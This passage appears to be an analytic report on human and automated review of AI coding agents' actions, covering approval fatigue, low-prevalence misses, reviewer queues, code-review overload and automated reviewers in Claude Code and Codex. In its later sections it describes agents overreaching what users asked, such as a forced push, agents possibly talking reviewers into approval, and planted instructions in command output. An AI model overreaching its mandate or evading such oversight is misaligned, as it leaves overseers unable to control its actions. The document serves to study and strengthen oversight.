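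More experienced reviewers do not always catch more errors. Technology employees caught 54% of wrong answers after several minutes of work, and experienced nurses working alone caught fewer errors than their junior colleagues. Knowledge of the particular system may matter more than general skill, since all three people at Citibank worked with loans but did not know what one screen required. The effect of stakes is even harder to estimate from these experiments, because no participant would have lost data or money, or harmed a patient, by approving a bad request.

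An organization can still use the range for decisions that do not depend on the exact rate. At $2.30 per review, checking changes to suppliers' bank details breaks even at a catch rate of 1.5%, so it would be worthwhile even if reviewers were as inattentive as the testers were late in their sessions. If an engineer has to interrupt other work and the review costs $12.80, the break-even rate rises to 8.5%, which is between the testers' late rate and their average. The organization then needs to measure how often its own reviewers catch such a change.

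## Why reviewers approve without looking

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the individual permission requests they see. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve actions without examining them. That may well be true, but the approval rate can't prove it, because nearly every request is harmless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all requests. The table shows five imaginary reviewers at that rate of harmful requests.

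| Reviewer | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Catches everything but is overcautious | 100% | 3% | 96.9% |
| Catches as much as Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 3% | 97.0% |
| Rejects 3% at random without reading | 3% | 3% | 97.0% |
| Approves everything without reading | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The three reviewers who approve about 97% of requests catch anywhere from 3% to 100% of the harmful ones.

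Approval rates also depend on how much risk a reviewer will accept. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had an AI model judge 125 proposed actions in the roles of different reviewers. The cautious reviewer considered 45 actions safe to run unreviewed, while the pragmatic one considered 87 safe. Two attentive people could differ in the same way.

Users' settings are better evidence that people avoid reviewing. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users have switched them off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules cover an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any program, so they permit nearly everything. Some of these users may be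 working in a disposable environment where an agent can do little damage. Either way, the 97% figure covers only the requests that still reach a person.

Users still reject 39% of plans, so something about the individual requests probably makes them less likely to object.

### When harmful requests are rare

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

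*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, a 2007 study of 20 people by Fleck and Mitroff, found the same pattern. The table shows the results for the ten people who could not change their answers. A false alarm means reporting a tool that isn't there, which corresponds to rejecting a harmless request.

| Images with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% |
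| 10% | 19% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% |

In the signal detection formula from the previous section, z(d) − z(f) measures how well people tell the two kinds of image apart. It is about 3.7 in every row. By this measure, people were just as good at recognizing tools when tools were rare, but they needed stronger evidence to report one.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much less willing to report a target, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but did not reliably change their ability to recognize one. The drop in willingness was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger drops, which may be a sign of publication bias, so the average may be too high.

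The shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Reviewers at an approval gate probably get this feedback unevenly. A harmless action they approve runs without trouble, which encourages them to approve the next one, but an action they reject never runs, so they may not find out whether they prevented any harm.

The effect also occurs in real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a separate session, so half the cases they saw had cancer. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers during normal work, more than twice the rate in the separate session, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In ordinary screening,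 three or four women in 1,000 have breast cancer, close to the harmful-action rate in the running example.

A reviewer can also catch common problems but miss rare ones. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items in luggage. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to see. Even so, a reviewer who regularly catches wrong payment amounts may fail to catch the first request to delete the payment records.

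### Tiredness, habit and wandering attention

Approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person handles many requests, could come from tiredness or from a learned habit. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, make a similar distinction for warnings in hospital software. Clinicians may have too much to process, or they may stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. A break should help an overloaded reviewer but may do little for one who has learned to expect harmless requests.

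Tiredness does not explain the 2007 results well. Half the participants searched for the rarest tools first and half last, and the order made no systematic difference. The program also prompted participants to take a break after every 200 images.

Fleck and Mitroff argue that people often saw the tool but had already pressed the key for "no tool". They let another ten participants correct their previous answer. When tools were rarest, these participants missed 27% of them at first but only 10% after corrections. A reviewer who clicks "approve" too quickly on an irreversible action can correct the mistake only if the software waits a few seconds before running the action.

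Haste explains radiologists' errors less convincingly, since they typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that rarity explained missed tumors, and cited a radiology study that found no significant effect. The later mammography study, which put cases into radiologists' normal work, suggests they were wrong.

Mind wandering may account for much of the effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people who each searched 1,420 screens for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the screens, they reported whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and on screens with a target, their minds wandered more if targets were rare. Once the analysis included mind wandering, the rarity of the targets added little to its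 predictions.

Dewis and colleagues still think rarity probably has some direct effect, since much earlier research supports one. Their measure of mind wandering also relies on self-reports, and people who suspect they have just missed a target may be more likely to say their mind had wandered.

The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% to 5%, which fits any of these explanations. Measuring whether the rate recovers after a break would help distinguish between them.

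### Warnings that are usually unimportant

Doctors face something like an approval gate when prescribing software warns them that two drugs may interact. They often override such warnings, according to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020). *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at one hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020.

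A doctor can override a warning and still act on it. The two most common reasons doctors in Medina gave, covering 60% of overrides, were that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. Some may have meant it, but others may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest.

Many overrides are also correct. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug-interaction alerts at primary care practices, where the software had already filtered out many unimportant alerts. Clinicians still overrode 60% of those that remained. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the clinicians who overrode alerts most often and judged 68% of them appropriate. The other 32% put patients at greater risk of problems such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

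The timing of a request also affects whether reviewers look at it closely. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and getting an alert about updating the patient's resuscitation status, which was not a priority then. Similarly, a coding agent's requests often arrive while the user is thinking about the program they want to finish.

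### Trust in the agent

A reviewer may also approve a request because they trust the agent that made it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also describe anchoring, where people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. At an approval gate, the reviewer usually sees the agent's chosen action first, often with an explanation.

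It is reasonable to trust an agent that is right 999 times in 1,000, but a reviewer may learn that trust from routine work and then apply it to an unfamiliar action. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

People reject many plans, but they may still approve the actions that follow without looking. A developer might read and approve a plan to clear out old test storage, then approve every deletion without checking it. Even a developer who checks may learn nothing, because the command itself may not show that it affects a live system, as in the PocketOS deletion. After enough uninformative requests, checking seems pointless.

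### The reviewer's own incentives

In the running example, a reviewer who handles 50 requests a day would see one harmful request about every 20 working days. Spending a minute reading each request would take nearly 17 hours over that period and cost the organization $1,500, which is worth paying for a decent chance of avoiding a $20,000 loss. But the reviewer gives up two days of other work and usually has nothing to show for it. They feel the delay immediately, while the loss is rare and may fall on a customer or another department.

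Someone supervising their own agent has another reason to approve, because they want the task finished. Anthropic reports that permission fatigue was pushing engineers at the payroll company Gusto to bypass the checks entirely. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from the actions they approve, and that employers drop output targets that discourage careful review.

Better incentives probably help only somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards reduced the effect of rarity, but rarity still influenced people more. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people's own motivation can also help. Most other remedies have worked poorly, although *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes some success with a short burst of practice in which targets were common and people got full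 feedback. This is one argument for seeded tests, which make harmful requests less rare.

### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

If each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, reviewing more actions could let more harmful ones through. Turan simulated this with the 125 actions a coding agent had proposed, after labeling 83 of them dangerous. Software gave each action a risk score, sent those above a threshold to a reviewer, and let the rest run.

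The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity, C. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. If ℓ is the number of requests so far, the catch rate is:

**r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))**

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls to 50% by the 50th request and to 20% by the 65th, where it stays. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that get through, including those the software lets run.

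| Capacity | Reviewer sees everything | Best setting | Share of actions reviewed at best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 56% | 64% |
| 25 | 57% | 42% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% | 72% |

For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions get through if the reviewer sees all 125 actions, and about 35 if they see only the 80 with the highest scores. The software lets some dangerous actions run, but it also removes many harmless requests that would have tired the reviewer.

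Sending the reviewer fewer requests helps only if the actions the software leaves out are mostly harmless. Suppose it chose the 80 actions at random, and dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue. By Turan's formula, about 59% of the dangerous actions would get through, compared with 52% if the reviewer saw everything.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to data from people, so the simulation shows what would happen if reviewers tired this way, but does not measure whether they do. Turan also acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. Even when most exhausted, the simulated reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, more than the 17% that Anthropic's testers caught early in their sessions. Two thirds of the simulated actions are dangerous, so the simulation leaves out the effect of danger being rare. The simulated reviewer also never rests,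 although under the same formula five fresh reviewers with 25 requests each would catch every dangerous action.

The argument is more realistic with the testers' figures. If a reviewer caught 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, reviewing 500 requests would catch about 6% of the harmful actions. Reviewing only 50 would catch more if those 50 contained more than about 37% of the harmful actions. This assumes that the catch rate falls because reviewers handle many requests, which the experiment did not establish.

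### Whether relying on agents erodes the skill to oversee them

Mitchell and colleagues argue that, over time, reviewers may lose the ability to recognize a harmful action even when they look carefully. They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about the "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice, but they still have to step in when something unusual goes wrong, which is when they need the most skill. New employees who work with agents from the start may never learn the job well enough to judge the agents' work.

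They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on user approval, and tired users approve whatever is easy to read, the agents could learn to write confident summaries that people skim. Careless approval would then make later requests harder to judge.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study that raised concerns that doctors who perform colonoscopies lose skill after using AI. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, and workers' own reports that they find it hard to stay engaged. None of this measures whether people catch fewer harmful actions after months of approving an agent's requests. Much of it concerns people who had AI help with the work itself, so it may not apply to a reviewer who still does the same work by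 hand.

Skill loss probably doesn't explain the testers' low catch rate either, because the rate fell within a single session, and people don't forget what a dangerous command looks like that quickly. If skills do erode, catch rates could fall further over the years.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through many steps and authorizing its actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. Their argument is a good reason not to count on adaptation, but it does not show that reviewers are losing skill.

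They recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. For a database engineer, that could mean restoring a backup by hand every few months. An organization with enough reviewers could start with some of them and compare their catch rates with those of colleagues who only approve requests.

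## Staffing and waiting time as agents do more

Reviewing twice as many actions costs about twice as much, because a person has to look at each one. Suppose an action costs $0.05 in computing and $2.30 to review, as in the running example. For 100,000 actions, the organization pays $5,000 for the agent and $230,000 for review. Even a free agent would lower that total by only about 2%.

Review also limits how much time a faster agent can save. Suppose an agent takes 45 seconds to prepare an action and a person takes 60 seconds to review it, for a total of 105 seconds. An agent ten times as fast would cut the total to 64.5 seconds, making the whole process about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the agent took no time, the process would be only 1.75 times as fast.

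Running more agents doesn't remove the limit. If the only reviewer handles 60 requests an hour, the agents together can complete at most 60 reviewed actions an hour. But if only one action in 100 needs review, that reviewer can support agents that take 6,000 actions an hour. The share of actions that need review therefore matters much more than the speed of the agents.

### How a queue forms

The wait for a reviewer depends mainly on how many requests arrive per hour (the arrival rate, λ) and how many each reviewer can handle per hour (the service rate, μ). With n reviewers, the share of time they are busy is ρ = λ ÷ (nμ). While ρ is above 100%, the queue grows.

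Queues also form when reviewers are busy well below 100% of the time, because requests arrive at irregular times and some take much longer to review than others. Reviewers can't use a quiet period to get ahead on requests that haven't arrived yet, so several can still come in at once and have to wait. The less spare time a team has, the longer it takes to clear a backlog, and a team that is nearly always busy is still working through one backlog when the next begins.

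Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for a single reviewer:

**average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + v) ÷ 2 × average review time**

Here v measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). If reviews take a minute on average and v is 1, the average wait is one minute when the reviewer is busy half the time, nine minutes when busy 90% of the time and 99 minutes when busy 99% of the time.

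For several reviewers, take a separate example in which each handles 60 requests an hour, requests arrive at random, and v is again 1. The average wait is the chance that a new request finds everyone busy, divided by the team's spare capacity per hour. For three reviewers, that chance is:

**X ÷ (1 + a + a²/2 + X), where a = λ/μ and X = a³ ÷ (6 × (1 − ρ))**

At 125 requests an hour, a request has a 48% chance of having to wait and reviewers could handle another 55 an hour, so the average wait is 0.48 ÷ 55 hours, or about 32 seconds. At 175 requests an hour, the chance rises to 95% and the spare capacity falls to five an hour, so the average wait is about 11 minutes.

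| Requests per hour | Three reviewers: time busy | Three reviewers: average wait | Four reviewers: time busy | Four reviewers: average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 69% | 32 seconds | 52% | 6 seconds |
| 150 | 83% | 84 seconds | 63% | 13 seconds |
| 165 | 92% | 3.4 minutes | 69% | 20 seconds |
| 175 | 97% | 11 minutes | 73% | 26 seconds |
| 178 | 99% | 29 minutes | 74% | 29 seconds |

These are long-run averages. A team that starts each morning with an empty queue would have shorter waits than those in the bottom rows, because the long queues that cause those waits take many hours to build up.

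When reviewers are near full capacity, the cost of review rises faster than volume. If the $0.50 delay cost in the running example reflects a 32-second wait, an 11-minute wait costs almost $11. That raises the total cost of a review from $2.30 to about $12.60 and the break-even catch rate from 11.5% to 63%, so a review that is usually worthwhile can lose money at busy times.

### When to add a fourth reviewer

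At 175 requests an hour, a fourth reviewer cuts the wait for each request by nearly 11 minutes, saving about 32 hours of waiting for every hour they work. At $90 an hour, they are worth hiring if an hour of waiting costs more than about $2.80. At 125 requests an hour, they save less than one hour of waiting per hour worked, so an hour of waiting would have to cost about $100 to justify hiring them.

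Making review times less variable also shortens the wait. If every review took exactly one minute, the 11-minute wait would roughly halve. If 19 reviews in 20 took half a minute and the other took ten and a half minutes, the average would still be one minute, but the wait would be over half an hour. An organization could send long scripts to a separate reviewer so that simple requests don't wait behind them.

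Bartolucci and Vivo show that, for the same reason, an agent can reduce the average work per task and still make people wait longer. Suppose an average of three tasks arrive each hour, and one person does each by hand in exactly ten minutes. The average wait is five minutes. With an agent, the person spends four minutes reviewing each task, but one task in 15 contains an error that they miss and later spend an hour repairing. The average work per task falls to eight minutes, but the average wait rises to 12. But at 5.7 tasks an hour, the person would be busy 95% of the time without the agent, and the agent would cut the average wait from 95 minutes to 57. They assume that repairs always work, so the hour of repair understates the harm from irreversible actions.

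### Bursts and nights

Agents can produce many requests at once. Suppose one finishes a large job and submits 100 requests while other requests arrive at 125 an hour. Three reviewers can handle 55 extra requests an hour, so they take almost two hours to clear the backlog. Four reviewers clear it in 52 minutes. If the other requests arrive at 175 an hour, three reviewers need 20 hours to clear it.

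Human organizations have seen similar surges. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

Requests also build up overnight. If agents submit 20 an hour during the 16 hours when nobody is reviewing, 320 are waiting in the morning. With another 125 arriving each hour during the day, three reviewers need nearly six hours to catch up, and four need less than three. If the agents work at full speed all night, 2,000 requests are waiting in the morning, and with three reviewers the backlog grows by 1,560 a day. Keeping three reviewers on duty around the clock takes about 13 people working 40 hours a week, before holidays and sick leave.

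### What to do when requests exceed capacity

When reviewers get more requests than they can handle, an organization can hire more reviewers, slow the agents down, automatically reject requests that aren't reviewed in time, or review each request less carefully.

Hiring works if the number of reviewers can keep up with the work. Naito assumes that an organization adds capacity at a steady rate while the work to review grows by a fixed percentage each year, and proves that the work eventually exceeds capacity. If the number of reviewers would otherwise stay the same, multiplying it by k delays that point by ln(k) ÷ ln(1 + g) years, where g is the annual growth rate of the work. Doubling the team delays it by 2.6 years at 30% growth, but by less than eight months if the work triples every year.

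Naito's examples are patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where outsiders decide how much to submit. A company, however, can limit how much its own agents submit, and if each reviewed action earns more than its review costs, the company can afford to hire reviewers in proportion to volume. New reviewers still have to learn the systems they are approving changes to, so hiring won't help with a sudden surge.

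Slowing the agents does little harm if nobody is waiting for them. The software could stop an agent from proposing more irreversible actions once a certain number are pending, and let it continue with other work. Naito suggests limiting the expected review work, estimated from things software can count, instead of the number of submissions. For an approval gate, these might include the length of a script or the number of customer records it changes. If the limit were on the number of requests, an agent could stay within it by packing more into each one.

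Letting requests expire blocks both harmless and harmful actions. In the running example, stopping a harmless action costs $10, while letting an unreviewed action run costs $20 on average, so letting requests expire costs less. The agent should not resubmit the same request after it expires, or the queue will never shrink. The log should record expired requests separately from those a person rejected, because counting them together would inflate the reviewers' rejection rate.

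### Less careful review as the default

If the organization does none of these things, its reviewers will probably speed up, even if no one decides to lower the standard. In the example with 175 requests an hour, cutting the average review from 60 seconds to 54 reduces the wait from 11 minutes to less than two. People notice the shorter wait but not the harmful actions that reviewers miss by spending six seconds less on each request. Bartolucci and Vivo find that speeding up can be rational, because every extra minute on one item delays all the others. In their model, busier reviewers let more items through unchecked and spend less time on those they do check.

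*Counting the Bandages* gives a search formula that can be used to estimate roughly how many harmful actions reviewers miss when they have less time. If a harmful action takes five minutes to find on average, a one-minute review catches 18% of them and a 30-second review catches 9.5%. If the number of requests doubles and reviewers cut their time on each from one minute to 30 seconds, they catch only 5% more harmful actions in total and miss more than twice as many. This estimate leaves out any loss of attention under the heavier load.

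Patent examination provides some evidence that review gets worse when reviewers have less time per case. Examiners get less time per application when they are promoted. Naito cites research finding that they then search less and grant more patents, and that the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes preventing this by setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk and each period. If the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The report leaves the numbers to each organization. In the example, a limit of 50 requests an hour for each of the three reviewers would keep the average wait at 84 seconds. The right limit may be much lower, because it should depend on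 both the length of the queue and how many requests a person can judge well.

Reid and colleagues recommend tracking how long requests have been waiting, how many each reviewer approves per hour, how long reviewers spend on each one, how often they escalate or override a decision, and what share of planted errors they catch. Queue length is a poor measure by itself, since the easiest way to shorten the queue is to approve everything.

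### What happened to code review

The best measurements of overloaded reviewers come from software development, where a proposed change to a program, called a pull request, often needs a colleague's review before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

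| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

By these figures, the number of pull requests with a written comment grew about 1.7 times, not much more than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. This looks like a limit on how much careful review each person does, although someone can read a change closely and have no comments.

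Waiting times fell after peaking in 2025, but careful review was still slower in 2026 than before the surge. At the peak, the slowest tenth of all merged changes took 66 hours or more. For changes that received a written comment, the same measure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass human reviewers. Some of this was deliberate, since the company introduced automatic approval late in the period, but the drop in the thoroughness of human reviews seems less deliberate.

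The quality of the company's code does not appear to have dropped suddenly. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues note that these measures don't capture outages or long-term maintenance problems. They also provide little evidence about whether lighter review is safe for irreversible actions.

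Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* reports worse results, based on data from 22,000 developers. Between each organization's periods of lowest and highest AI use, the median time in review rose by 441.5%, and merges without any review, human or automated, rose by 31.3%. Faros believes that reviewers could not keep up, and doubts that organizations chose to skip reviews. It also reports that production incidents per merged pull request more than tripled, which seems inconsistent with its report that monthly incidents rose by 58% while merges also increased. Faros sells software for managing AI coding, so it benefits if companies find these results alarming, but its data on skipped reviews agree with He and colleagues' findings.

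Agents' work often goes ahead without waiting for a person. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that in a sample of public projects, 57.7% of agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's in every month it examined, and that fewer of them received any review, though the share reviewed was rising. Fast merging therefore doesn't prove that reviewers have spare capacity.

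People seem to pay more attention to riskier changes. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports a median review time of 3.92 hours for agents' security-related pull requests, compared with about seven minutes for their other pull requests. The longer reviews also involved more discussion, so the extra time was not all idle waiting.

### The cost of verification across the economy

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini and two co-authors argue that the same limit will apply to the whole economy. As computing power and knowledge grow, the cost of automating a task falls quickly. The cost of checking the result depends on people:

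**cost to verify = expert's wage × time until a mistake shows ÷ expert's experience**

A compiler reveals some programming errors in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to show. Experience lets an expert anticipate the result, but experienced people cost more. A $90-an-hour reviewer who needs a minute costs $1.50 per review. A $180-an-hour expert costs $1.00 if they need 20 seconds and $2.00 if they need 40.

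Catalini and co-authors also distinguish understanding an agent's work from having time to check it. A manager who can judge one agent's output may not have time to judge the output of a hundred agents running at once. They predict that companies will respond by deploying unchecked work, because waiting for reviewers means giving up the savings from automation. Their model is theoretical, and they do not estimate the size of the effect. The prediction fits the code-review data fairly well, since output kept rising after human review fell behind.

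### Whether better tools can remove the limit

Better tools could let each reviewer handle more requests. If a clearer display cut the average review from 60 seconds to 30 without lowering the catch rate, the average wait with three reviewers and 175 requests an hour would fall from 11 minutes to about four seconds. Automated checks can also take over some of the work, and they start quickly. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that AI reviewers typically began within one to five minutes of a pull request being opened. If software could safely handle nine requests in ten, the same three reviewers could support ten times as many requests.

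In the study by He and colleagues, the revert rate stayed stable even though automated review covered most changes by the end, which is some evidence for this view. Catalini and co-authors also expect AI to help people check more work and to train new reviewers through simulated practice. They warn that using one AI system to check another can create false confidence if both make the same mistakes.

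Naito objects that a better tool gives a one-time gain while the workload keeps growing. In the example, halving the review time allows volume to double to 350 requests an hour, but then the reviewers are as busy as before and the average wait is back up to nearly six minutes. This assumes that tools improve only once. By Naito's mathematics, reviewers who start with spare capacity never fall behind if their total capacity grows by at least the same percentage as the workload. The AI progress that gives agents more to do may also keep improving the tools that check them.

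That is most plausible for work that software can check by itself. If a person must still read every request, each one takes some minimum time to review. A team of three that receives 1,000 requests an hour has less than 11 seconds for each one, however good the display is.

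## Using an automated reviewer to decide what people see

An automated reviewer can greatly reduce the number of requests that reach people by allowing most actions immediately and blocking those that look harmful or go beyond what the user asked for. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, new interactive sessions of Claude Code now start with this kind of review unless the user or their organization chooses otherwise.

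### A fast filter, then slower reasoning

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes an automated reviewer that skips actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file. Most shell commands and requests to outside services go to a fast filter, a model that answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. This second review costs more, but few actions need it.

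The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. The software hides the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into approving an action. It also hides the results of earlier commands, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

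Anthropic measured wrongful blocks on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and slower reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower reasoning removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through about one in nine of the harmful actions that the filter caught. The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also include only overreach that someone noticed.

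In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to a forced push.

### Review at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that checks only requests to go beyond those limits. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, it sees the results of earlier commands, and it can look up missing facts as long as it changes nothing.

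*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer checked the other 720 and denied seven. After four of those denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, people would have had to answer all 720 requests.

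OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, which included unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. It may have been right to block some of the other 0.9%, since users may have approved them without looking. The 90.3% is not comparable with Anthropic's 83%, which comes from real cases.

Most of the reduction in requests comes from the sandbox, which makes review unnecessary for 93% of actions. But an action inside the sandbox can still be irreversible. If the agent has permission to change a folder that holds the only copy of a file, it can delete that file without review.

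### Screening 100,000 actions

Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, as in the running example. If they all go through a reviewer with Anthropic's March error rates, the results are:

| | Flagged | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 83 | 17 |
| Harmless (99,900) | 400 | 99,500 |

About one in six flagged actions is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 of all the actions the agent proposes. The fast filter alone would flag about 8,600 actions, and one in 92 of those would be harmful.

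If the 483 flagged actions stay blocked, the organization avoids $1.66 million in losses and pays $4,000 for wrongful blocks. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its automated reviewer typically took about three seconds per decision and cost about $0.02 per coding task. Even at $0.02 per action, automated review of all 100,000 actions would cost $2,000. Human review of the same actions, with a catch rate of 13.6%, would cost $230,000 and prevent $272,000 in losses.

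Having people review everything the automated reviewer allows would not make sense. Those actions have an expected loss of about $3.42 each, so a $2.30 review would break even only if people caught 67% of the harmful ones. Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of the dangerous commands that its automated reviewer missed.

### Whether people should be able to release blocked actions

People could instead look at the 483 flagged actions and release the harmless ones. This is a small enough number to review carefully, but each mistaken release undoes a correct block. If q is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, and d and f are the person's catch rate and wrongful-rejection rate on flagged actions, letting people release them pays when:

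**(1 − q)(1 − f)W > q(1 − d)L + c**

The left side is the value of the harmless actions the person releases. The right side is the loss from the harmful actions they release, plus the cost of the review.

With the best display Hossain and colleagues tested, people approved 24% of harmful requests and 86% of harmless ones. At those rates, they would release about 20 of the 83 harmful actions, costing about $400,000, and about 343 of the 400 harmless ones. The reviews would cost about another $1,000. Letting people release flagged actions therefore saves money only if wrongly blocking a harmless action costs more than about $1,200. In the running example it costs $10, so the flagged actions should stay blocked.

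These rates come from different studies. Anthropic tested its reviewer on a coding agent's actions, while the volunteers judged office tasks in which half the requests were harmful. People might do much worse on flagged commands. Anthropic's testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that its automated reviewer blocked. At their error rate, the threshold would be about $3,700. But the commands appeared to them as ordinary permission requests. A person who knows that the reviewer has blocked an action, and that one in six blocked actions is harmful, might be more careful.

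The threshold also depends heavily on how many of the agent's actions are harmful. The next table keeps the error rates fixed.

| Harmful actions per 100,000 | Flagged actions that are harmful | Release pays if a wrongful block costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 6 | $1,200 |
| 10 | 1 in 49 | $120 |
| 1 | 1 in 483 | $14 |

When an agent is very reliable, nearly every action the automated reviewer flags is a false alarm, so it can make sense to let people release flagged actions. But people would probably become less careful as harmful actions became rarer, so the lower thresholds are likely to be too low.

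A wrongful block usually does little harm because the agent can try something else. Anthropic says the agent typically has to retry once, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials. A wrongful block does much more harm when there is no alternative. If it delays an urgent database repair by an hour, the company in the earlier downtime example loses $1,500 in profit, which is above the $1,200 threshold. But a mistaken repair might cost far more than $20,000, which would raise the threshold.

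An organization that lets users release denied actions can limit the damage this does. In Codex, a release allows one retry of the exact action that was denied. The reviewer is told that the user wants the action and checks it again. It can still deny the action if the organization's policy does not let users override that type of denial. Claude Code's reviewer should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave automated review or run the command personally.

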